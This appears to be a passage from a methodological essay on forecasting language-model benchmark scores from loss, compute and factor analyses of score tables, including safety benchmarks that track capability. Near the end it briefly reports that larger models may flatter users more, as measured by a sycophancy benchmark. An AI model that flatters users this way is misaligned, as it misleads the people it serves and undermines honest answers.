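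For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how training compute correlated with the score at each step, using models from five families. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the loss-based score was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting the loss into a probability did not change rank correlations, because the conversion is a monotone rescaling. Converting that probability into a share of the total across the answer options reduced the proportion of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and converting shares into right-or-wrong marks reduced it further. The Brier score, which earlier work had recommended as a smoother alternative to accuracy, did not restore the lost correlation.

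The damage comes from the wrong options. Suppose we ask three invented models for the capital of Australia and offer Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth:

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Loss on Canberra | Canberra's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.5 | 50% | 1 |
| Medium | 6% | 8% | 1% | 1% | 2.8 | 38% | 0 |
| Large | 12% | 8% | 1% | 1% | 2.1 | 55% | 1 |

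At every step, the probability of the right answer doubles and the loss on it falls by the same amount. But the medium model has also learned that Sydney is a famous Australian city, so it gets the question wrong. If 5 questions in a benchmark of 100 followed this pattern and the other results stayed the same, accuracy would fall by 5 points between the small and medium models, even though the loss on every right answer improved.

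In the real data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't average out as ordinary noise does, because moving probability from Perth to Sydney can change the mark, while moving it to Melbourne may not. I think this explains scores on individual questions better than scores on whole benchmarks, where average accuracy can be quite smooth.

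An earlier step is also uncertain. The scaling laws describe average loss on a large body of text, but the calculation above starts from the loss on the answer to one question. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of text, such as books, improved in parallel with loss on the training source. Loss on benchmark answers may not follow as closely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. Average loss can also fall because a model has become better at predicting sports reports, even if it is no better at chemistry.

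### Attempts to predict task scores

OpenAI publicized an early success with GPT-4 in 2023. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from about a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI predicted the mean logarithm of the pass rate, which is close to a loss because it rises with every increase in the chance of solving a problem.

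The mean log pass rate doesn't determine the ordinary score, and models with the same ordinary score can have different mean log pass rates. Suppose one model solves two problems with probabilities of 90% and 1%, and another with probabilities of 50% and 41%. Both have an average pass rate of 45.5%, but their mean log pass rates are −2.36 and −0.79. OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems can get worse with scale even when the overall trend is smooth.

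Meta's method for Llama 3 first predicted the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from compute, then used a sigmoid to convert that loss into accuracy. This avoids the unreliable step of inferring benchmark performance from the loss on general text. But accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options, which the method accounts for only through the sigmoid.

In 2024, Samir Gadre and colleagues related task error to general text loss. They found a nearly exponential relation when they averaged over many tasks, though individual tasks were harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined each of the 46 tasks in that study separately. Performance followed the simple law on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was very noisy, or stayed flat and then rose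 sharply.

The 39% figure comes from a test that is strict in one respect. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they classed sigmoid-like rises as irregular because these are hard to extrapolate. A few of the 28 tasks that failed might therefore follow some other stable curve. But a task on which bigger models do worse is far from passing, and the tasks came from well-known benchmarks rather than a set of unusual cases.

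More troublingly, comparisons of training data can depend on which text is used to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues trained models on different collections of web text, including C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4 text, models trained on either collection followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better, even though the models and their task scores stayed the same.

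Details of the experiment could also change the shape of a trend. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' study but followed a clean law in another group's study, which used a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second study, apparently because its models' losses spanned too narrow a range.

### The stronger results of 2025 and 2026

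Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, are more optimistic. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks straight from compute, leaving out loss altogether. Writing $Q$ for accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, their law is

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

They fitted the direct law to the smaller models and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its error averaged about 2 percentage points and was largest, at 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method averaged 4.4 and 4.7.

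The two-step method did worse even though loss and accuracy were closely related, with $R^2$ above 0.95. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. For example, if accuracy depends on loss as $1/(1+e^{8(L-L_0)})$, an error of 0.05 in predicted loss near the middle of the curve becomes an error of about 10 percentage points in predicted accuracy.

Good predictions of this kind don't show which curve is right. The table below compares their formula, using an invented exponent of 0.3, to a logistic curve that has the same scores at 1 and 10 units of compute.

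| Relative compute | Krajewski and colleagues' form | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 29% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 71% | 71% |
| 100 | 84% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 93% |

The two curves are almost identical in the upper half, so either could be used to forecast the next model's score. But they imply different scales for ability, because $-\log Q$ shrinks by equal factors in one and the odds of success grow by equal factors in the other.

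Krajewski and colleagues report that they kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed for their main law, used the same data mixture throughout, and fitted only scores at least 5 points above guessing. When they trained on C4 alone, the law still held on 8 of the benchmarks, but the models did no better than guessing on code and mathematics. The statement that accuracy follows a power law in compute is therefore a claim about one training recipe.

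Keeping the data fixed also helps reconcile the optimistic and pessimistic results about loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 14 to 600 million parameters, some trained repeatedly on the same text and others on paraphrases of it. On every task, the scores of all the models lay on a single rising or falling curve when plotted against loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues likewise found that two network designs shared one curve on several tasks. They conclude that equal loss implies similar capabilities if the training data stay the same, but not if the data change.

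A smooth law can also come from the mix of questions in a benchmark. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses an example in which models get several attempts at each question. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a question on one attempt, its chance of failing $k$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. Now suppose that the questions in a benchmark have values of $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is

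$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is close to a power law for large $k$. Failures fall from 50% after one attempt to 10% after 9 and 1% after 99. No individual question follows a power law, and a benchmark with more very hard questions would have a different exponent. Krajewski and colleagues found a power law in the number of attempts on HumanEval, and they leave open whether a mixture of difficulties explains it.

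### Whether a lawful loss validates a task score

Some argue that a model should gain real abilities as its loss falls. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, held that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced the text. For example, a model can better predict the end of a chemistry calculation if it can do the chemistry. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, call this the compression hypothesis because the model has to replace memorized text with shorter general rules.

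One objection to the general hypothesis linking loss to abilities is that it doesn't yield exact predictions. On this view, the claim that loss follows a power law can be proved wrong, since loss might stop falling, but it would interest few people if loss had no connection with abilities. The claim that new abilities will appear is more interesting, but it can hardly be proved wrong if nobody says which abilities or when. This objection works against the general hypothesis but not against Krajewski and colleagues, who named their benchmarks and so could have been shown wrong if their predictions had missed by 20 points.

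If the same curve has related loss to a task score across model sizes and designs, and has predicted the scores of larger models not used to fit it, then loss is good evidence of what the next model in that series will score. Developers can use it to choose between network designs without running every benchmark on a full-sized model. Loss is weaker evidence when scores are still at the level of guessing, because the flat stretches that Du and colleagues found there can't be used to predict when scores will start to rise.

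The transfer fails when something changes the score without the usual change in loss. New training data can do this, as the comparisons of C4 and RedPajama show, and so can a different set of wrong options. Reinforcement learning is another likely cause. This later stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so its task scores can rise without a matching fall in its loss on web text. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their laws to models that hadn't gone through such training, and warn that later stages can change accuracy. A smooth curve of task scores against reinforcement-learning compute would need its own tests on held-out runs, because the loss laws provide no evidence for it.

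If a benchmark score depends on loss through a fixed smooth curve, the score will have a smooth trend whatever the benchmark's questions are about. The trend is therefore no extra evidence that the benchmark measures the ability it is named after. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability models give to wrong answers also tends to rise with compute, and they suggest that researchers may be able to fit scaling laws to it. Such a law might predict very accurately how much probability the next model will give to Sydney as the capital of Australia, but that probability would not measure how well the model knows the capital.

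## Checking whether one curve fits many model families

Laws that link loss to task scores work best when the training data stay the same, so they mostly apply within one family of models. A curve shared by families with different data and designs looks like better evidence that scores measure something real. Ruan and colleagues found such curves with their observational scaling laws, but the horizontal axis comes from other benchmark scores, which limits what the fit can prove.

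### From a table of scores to a shared curve

The method starts with a table of scores that has a row for each of the 77 models and a column for each of eight benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), common sense and school science (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC Challenge), mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and understanding of several languages (XWinograd).

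Principal component analysis then shortens the table. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Here the first three components account for about 97% of the variation. A model $m$ therefore gets three coordinates, written together as $S_m$, and its score on benchmark $i$ is roughly a weighted sum of them:

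$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i \cdot S_m.$$

Ruan and colleagues call the first coordinate "general capability" because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second, which they call "reasoning," emphasizes mathematics and programming. The third mainly reflects programming.

Each family $f$ has its own efficiency in turning training compute $C$ into these coordinates, while a single sigmoid relates the coordinates to the score $Y$ on a new task:

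$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \log\frac{Y_m}{1-Y_m} \approx \beta \cdot S_m + \alpha.$$

The testable claim is that the constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every family. Suppose one family needs five times as much compute as another to reach the same coordinates. Its curve lies further right by a factor of five when task scores are plotted against compute, but if the claim holds, the two curves coincide when scores are plotted against the coordinates.

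Ruan and colleagues label the horizontal axis of their charts in Llama-2 compute, meaning the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match the model being plotted. The charts look like ordinary compute laws, but each model's position depends on its benchmark scores, so the charts can include GPT-4 even though OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training compute.

### The held-out tests

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, and predicted the other 30. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the arithmetic tasks they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that, because many of the models under the original limit were already near-perfect. They also removed GSM8K from the inputs. The coordinates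 predicted the rise on all four tasks much better than compute did. On a further task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast didn't match the shape of the trend.

Ruan and colleagues successfully forecast GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of models, which left only a few to predict. When they held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

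Curves fitted to weak models also predicted stronger models' GSM8K scores with and without two prompting methods. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and self-consistency takes the most common answer from several such attempts. The curves correctly showed that chain-of-thought helps more as models improve.

Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of these experiments, so the experiments weren't a fully independent test of the method. Their preregistered test avoids this problem. They published their formulas in May 2024 and by September had checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B, which used far more compute than any model used to fit the formulas. The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate. The forecast for GSM8K without chain-of-thought was somewhat inaccurate,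 but still better than a forecast based on compute.

### Newer models and missing scores

Developers now report different benchmarks for different models, so scores on a fixed set of eight are rarely available. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the possible scores were available. Their method predicts the missing scores from each model's average level and its values on two underlying factors. In tests on known scores that had been hidden, two factors gave the most accurate predictions, and adding more made them worse.

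They then simulated the arrival of new models. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, they predicted the model's other scores using only earlier models' scores and a few of its own. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last two figures understate the method's error because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, ten of the 30 errors are automatically zero, so the median of all 30 lies near the 27th percentile of the 20 real prediction errors. Even so, an error of 9.2 points when predicting from a single score shows that benchmarks still overlap a great deal in the era of reasoning models.

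That overlap may be due as much to the benchmarks as to the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It treats this as evidence of general capability, but also as a limitation of current testing, since many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

### Unrelated skills that improve together

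A dominant component doesn't require a single underlying ability. Take eight invented models, four small and four large, with these scores on three skills:

| Model | Arithmetic | Persian | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Small 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Small 3 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Small 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Large 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Large 2 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Large 3 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
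| Large 4 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Among the small models, or among the large ones, a model's arithmetic score does not help predict its Persian or chess score. The skills have nothing in common except that large models are better at all of them. Yet across all eight models, every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.8, and the first principal component accounts for 87% of the variation.

In general, if $k$ skills vary equally and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the first component's share is

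$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

With eight skills and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 82.5%, close to the share that Ruan and colleagues found for their eight benchmarks. Their benchmarks are probably related, but we can't conclude that from the 80% figure.

The component would also predict scores that weren't used to build it. If we added a fourth unrelated skill that depended on size in the same way, the average of the first three scores would account for about 74% of the variation in the fourth. So we can summarize many scores with one number, and use that number to predict a score we haven't seen, without having found an ability that produces them.

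In 1904, Charles Spearman explained the correlations between people's test scores by a single general intelligence, and psychologists have argued about that explanation ever since. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes two alternatives. Different tests may draw on overlapping sets of many small processes, or skills may help one another develop. Either would make scores correlate without a single general ability. Krakauer adds that each AI model is designed to improve on the last, so early models do badly across the tests and later ones do well, which raises the correlations further.

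Naming the smaller components is harder still, because the data don't determine them uniquely. We could replace the first two coordinates with

$$S_1' = \frac{S_1+S_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad S_2' = \frac{S_1-S_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

and adjust the weights to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but "general capability" and "reasoning" would have become two mixtures of both. Ruan and colleagues also tried a decomposition that forbids negative weights. It gave a different set of components, which they could interpret too and which also rose smoothly with compute.

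Their formula for three-digit subtraction shows that scores can be predicted without identifying the ability behind them. The largest weight, 34.3, is on XWinograd, the multilingual test, and the next largest, 20.4, is on HumanEval. If the other scores stay fixed, ten more points on XWinograd multiply the predicted odds of a correct subtraction by about 31, while ten more points on WinoGrande cut them by more than half. These weights happened to work for this set of models and benchmarks, and they aren't good evidence that subtraction depends mostly on understanding several languages.

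### Separating capabilities from model size

Kearns tried to improve on both principal components and the factor models that psychologists use. A factor model gives each benchmark an error term of its own:

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ is a model's scores, $f$ its latent abilities, $L$ the weights that connect them, and $e$ the effects specific to each benchmark, such as those of an awkward answer format. Principal component analysis has no $e$ term, so these effects can end up in the capability estimates. Ordinary factor models include $e$ but leave out model size. Kearns attributes the dominant factor they tend to find to this omission.

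Kearns's *structured capabilities model* keeps the error term and makes each ability depend on the number of parameters $n$:

$$f = w\log n + \varepsilon, \qquad x' = Lf + e.$$

The scores $x'$ are log-odds adjusted for guessing, so using them assumes the logistic curve from scaling laws. The data were scores from 4,395 AI models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The table gives each factor model's approximation error (lower is better) and the share of the common variation that its largest factors explain.

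| Version | Approximation error | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size term | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Log-odds scores, no size term | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Log-odds scores with size term | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Adding size made the approximation slightly worse but improved two other measures of fit, which penalize a model for extra constants. Rescaling the scores from percentages to log-odds removed the dominant factor. It had already split in the second version, which has no size term, so its disappearance does not confirm Kearns's claim that it only stood in for size.

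Other results suggest that size is only part of the explanation. The relation between the dominant factor and size had an $R^2$ of 0.47, and controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. But parameter count is a crude measure of scale. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B are almost the same size, but Llama-2-7B had nearly seven times the training compute and scored 44% on MMLU, compared with 26% for Pythia-6.9B.

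To test prediction, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models on the missing task to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error, in log-odds, was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The structured model predicted better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its advantage over principal components was well within chance ($p = 0.64$), and a single task, on the order of events in time, accounted for about 70% of the gap in average error. Both methods predicted clearly better than size alone, so even the principal components must capture more than parameter count.

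Kearns interprets the structured model's three main factors as capabilities. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second covers some reasoning and sensitivity to meaning, as in sarcasm, and the third covers reasoning over many steps. But the factors may partly sort tasks by difficulty, because they rise at successively larger model sizes, and tasks that become solvable at about the same size will correlate for that reason alone. Kearns acknowledges that this exploratory analysis doesn't test a theory about which abilities exist.

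### Coding and science scores at the frontier

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, looked at just two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 34 models from ten developers, the scores had a correlation of 0.72 and followed the line

$$\text{GPQA} = 46.4 + 0.513 \times \text{SWE-bench}.$$

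A correlation of 0.72 means that one score accounts for only about half the variation in the other. Two skills would also correlate if developers improved them separately over the same two years, so the correlation alone doesn't establish what Amin describes as cooperation between capabilities.

A single line fits the different developers' models only loosely. A one-point gain on SWE-bench went with a gain of 1.15 points on GPQA for Google's models but only 0.23 for DeepSeek's. These slopes are uncertain because each developer contributed only a few models and most scores came from the developers themselves. When Amin fitted the line leaving out one developer at a time and used it to predict that developer's GPQA scores, the average error ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic.

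Five later models all fell inside the range that the line predicted, but the range was so wide that they were unlikely to fall outside it. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench, the predicted GPQA score is anywhere from 71% to 104%.

The relation also changes as scores on a benchmark approach the maximum. The top five models on SWE-bench were within 1.3 points of one another, while their GPQA scores differed by up to 9.1 points, so SWE-bench scores can barely predict GPQA scores among such models. Giving GPT-5.4 more computation to answer with, without changing the model itself, also moved it 7.8 points relative to the line.

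### Checks to run on a shared curve

Four checks help to show how much a shared curve can support:

1. *Hold out whole families.* Ruan and colleagues' main split put Llama-2-7B in the fitting set and its larger siblings in the test set. Leaving out every Llama model would show whether the curve applies to a family it has never seen. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead estimates the differences between families and their uncertainty. If those differences are large, a single curve isn't an adequate description.
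2. *Hold out the newest models.* The formula should be fixed before they appear, as in the preregistered test. Scores given to the method shouldn't count as successful predictions, and the predicted range should be narrow enough for a model to fall outside it.
3. *Compare with a scale-only model.* In the invented table above, size alone accounts for 80% of the variation in each skill, so it would beat the 74% from averaging other scores. Real components usually beat compute or size. But pooled compute is an easy opponent, since it ignores differences in efficiency, and a fairer one would give each family its own compute curve. Ruan and colleagues also needed two or three components to beat compute consistently, which is a warning for single-number summaries such as the ECI.
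4. *See whether the factors keep their meaning.* This means fitting older and newer models separately and comparing which benchmarks get the large weights.

The evidence on the last check is mixed. All 133 benchmarks in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table have weights of the same sign on the first component, so a general factor seems to persist. But the second component, which grouped mathematics with programming in Ruan and colleagues' analysis, has coding and competition mathematics at opposite ends in the newer data.

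Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance across four benchmarks fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. But the 64% figure comes from only four models. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks have nothing in common.

Factors can also be too imprecise to rank models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) extracts three factors from answers to individual questions and names them quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. On each factor, the uncertainty ranges for the top five models' ranks all include first place, and many span dozens or even hundreds of places.

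Changing one skill on purpose gives better evidence of a separate ability than any of these correlations. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training Llama-2-7B further, mostly on computer code. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the model's HumanEval score rose from 13% to 34% after this training, while its MMLU score fell from 44% to 31% and its HellaSwag score from 78% to 61%. Programming can therefore improve while general scores get worse, as we would expect if it were partly a separate ability. But HumanEval is the only programming test in that table, so we can't tell whether CodeLlama became better at programming in general or only at short problems like HumanEval's.

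## Weighing a correlation with training compute

The factors that researchers extract from benchmark scores have no support outside the benchmarks. A correlation with training compute could provide some, because compute doesn't depend on any test. Psychologists use the term *criterion evidence* for a measure's correlation with an outside variable, the criterion. For example, an admissions test gains credibility if high scorers later get good degrees.

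### Why compute is a tempting criterion

Compute is a physical count on a ratio scale, and a developer can calculate it before asking the model a single question. The usual estimate is

$$C = 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, comes to about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

But a good degree is the outcome that an admissions test should predict, whereas compute is an input to training. Age is a closer analogy for compute. Children's vocabularies grow with age, so if scores on a vocabulary test correlate with age, they probably aren't random. But shoe size also correlates with age, so the correlation doesn't show that the test measures vocabulary.

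A score also doesn't become a ratio scale by correlating with one. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues make a related point in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). Suppose a model's error rate $\epsilon$ falls as a power of compute. Then $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which counts the "nines" of reliability, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, while accuracy flattens out near 100%. If one developer always uses a hundred times as much compute as another, its lead in nines stays constant while its lead in accuracy shrinks towards zero. Both measures rank the models exactly as compute does, so agreement with that ranking can't show whether the lead is lasting or vanishing.

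### Sigmoid fits and their errors

David Owen's 2024 study fitted sigmoids to BIG-Bench and MMLU scores as a function of compute. Averaging over many tasks can make such a relation look much tighter, because the peculiarities of single tasks partly cancel out. Suppose 23 skills each have a correlation of 0.6 with log compute and are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between their average and log compute is then

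$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + (1-0.6^2)/23}} \approx 0.96.$$

The average doesn't measure any single ability, yet it tracks compute far better than any of the skills does. The same caution applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues found that their latent abilities rise in a roughly straight line with log compute, which we should expect if scores are sigmoid in log compute and a logistic link converts them into abilities. Fogelson and colleagues, however, take the line as a sign that capability is best measured on a scale logarithmic in compute.

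In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran a larger test on thousands of openly available models. They fitted sigmoids to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, then checked the curves against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

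Compute helps predict scores, but much of the sigmoid's apparent success comes from the scores being easy to predict even without it. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's error was 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute had an error of 3.6. On a second measure, which also counts how far scores fall from the curve, the sigmoid was about 21% better than the flat line.

### Safety benchmarks that track compute

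If a correlation with training compute could show what a test measures, tests meant to measure different things should correlate with compute differently. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for benchmarks that AI safety researchers use. The paper's title, *Safetywashing*, means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, using the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models that had usable estimates. In this table of their results, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

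| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
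| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests designed to measure much the same thing. TruthfulQA and ETHICS scores correlate with compute about as strongly, but these correlations don't show that truthfulness and moral knowledge are the same property.

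The bottom rows matter as much as the top ones. Larger models may really flatter their users more, so the sycophancy result doesn't mean the test is bad. Someone who kept only the benchmarks whose scores rise with compute could throw out a test that had detected a real problem.

Scores on different parts of one benchmark can correlate with general capability in opposite directions. BBQ consists of questions that invite social stereotypes, all labeled as tests of "bias". The correlation is −0.37 when the context leaves the answer open, but 0.77 when the context supplies it. In the second case, the questions test reading comprehension.

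The choice of scoring rule can have a similar effect. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. On MMLU, calibration measured by the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a developer could report better "calibration" after only training a more accurate model.

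Ren and colleagues conclude that a highly correlated benchmark probably measures general capability rather than a distinct safety property. The correlations don't justify this conclusion, because truthfulness could be a separate property that also improves with scale, just as children's vocabulary and foot size both grow with age. The data do support a weaker claim, that a larger model's higher TruthfulQA score is not evidence of any safety work beyond making the model larger. Their practical warning depends only on this claim.

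The exact figures are also uncertain. With 21 independent models, a correlation of 0.83 would have a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Many of these models come from the same model families, so the real range is probably wider.

### Holding the release date fixed

Newer models usually have more compute, but they also have better training data and methods. A *partial correlation* estimates how closely two variables would still be related among models with the same value of a third. For score $s$, log compute $c$ and release date $d$, it is

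$$r_{sc\cdot d} = \frac{r_{sc} - r_{sd}\,r_{cd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sd}^2)(1-r_{cd}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.90 between score and compute, 0.90 between score and date, and 0.85 between compute and date. Then

$$r_{sc\cdot d} = \frac{0.90 - 0.90 \times 0.85}{\sqrt{(1-0.81)(1-0.7225)}} = \frac{0.135}{0.230} \approx 0.59.$$

Before adjusting for date, compute accounts for 81% of the variation in scores. After adjusting, it accounts for about 35% of the variation that date leaves unexplained. This second figure is very sensitive to the correlation between compute and date. If that correlation were 0.95 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation between compute and scores would be only 0.33, and compute would account for about 11% of the remaining variation.

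A wide range of models also inflates the original correlation. Epoch AI points out that models released far apart in time rank similarly on almost any benchmark. A correlation of 0.90 across a wide range of compute falls to about 0.57 among models with a third of that spread, if the underlying line and the scatter around it stay the same. A high correlation may therefore mainly reflect the inclusion of much older models such as GPT-2.

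Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, controlled for both release period and developer, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in the log-odds of success, the developer for 14% and the release period for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Even after adjusting for period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

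Compute still had a clear effect among models from the same period and developer, where a tenfold increase multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. This is better evidence than a raw correlation because it doesn't just reflect newer models being better. But among major developers' models, a tenfold increase multiplied the odds by 3.0 in the smaller half and by only 1.6 in the larger half.

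At the frontier, compute looks more important. In Mertens and colleagues' breakdown of the best models' scores, it accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times as much compute, but this relies on an outside estimate because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the figure. The broad result doesn't depend on GPT-4.5, since scaling remained the main driver of frontier progress when all models with estimates from that source were dropped.

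Other benchmarks are less tied to scale. Zhang and colleagues estimated the highest scores that models with 13 billion parameters could reach at different times. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, the estimate rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Later models of that size may have had more training text and therefore more compute. Still, model size alone would not account for most of the change in mathematics scores.

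### A general factor that scales and specific factors that hardly do

A benchmark score mixes what the test shares with other tests and what is peculiar to it. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, separated the two using more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ran until 2025. In their *bifactor* model, the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

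$$P_{ij} = \sigma(a_j\,g_i + c_j\,f_{ik} - b_j),$$

where $g_i$ is the model's general ability and $f_{ik}$ its extra ability on benchmark $k$, from which the question comes. The constants $a_j$ and $c_j$ determine how much each ability matters for that question, and $b_j$ is its difficulty.

They then estimated how each factor changes with model size, adjusting for post-training type and for who submitted the model. The stability index is close to 1 if the slope barely changes when they repeat the analysis with other samples of questions.

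| Factor | Change with ten times the parameters | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

A GPQA score can therefore rise with model size almost entirely through the general factor, which GPQA shares with the other tests. The correlation is then criterion evidence for that shared factor, but not for the part of the score that would make GPQA a test of science.

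Several features of the method weaken the result. The predictor is the number of parameters, which is a poor proxy for compute. The bifactor model also assigns whatever the benchmarks have in common to the general factor, so that factor will mostly absorb the effect of size, which raises scores on every benchmark. Science and mathematical ability may still grow with size despite their small slopes, because their factors contain only the variation that the general factor doesn't explain. The MMLU-Pro slope is more informative because it is in addition to the general factor's slope.

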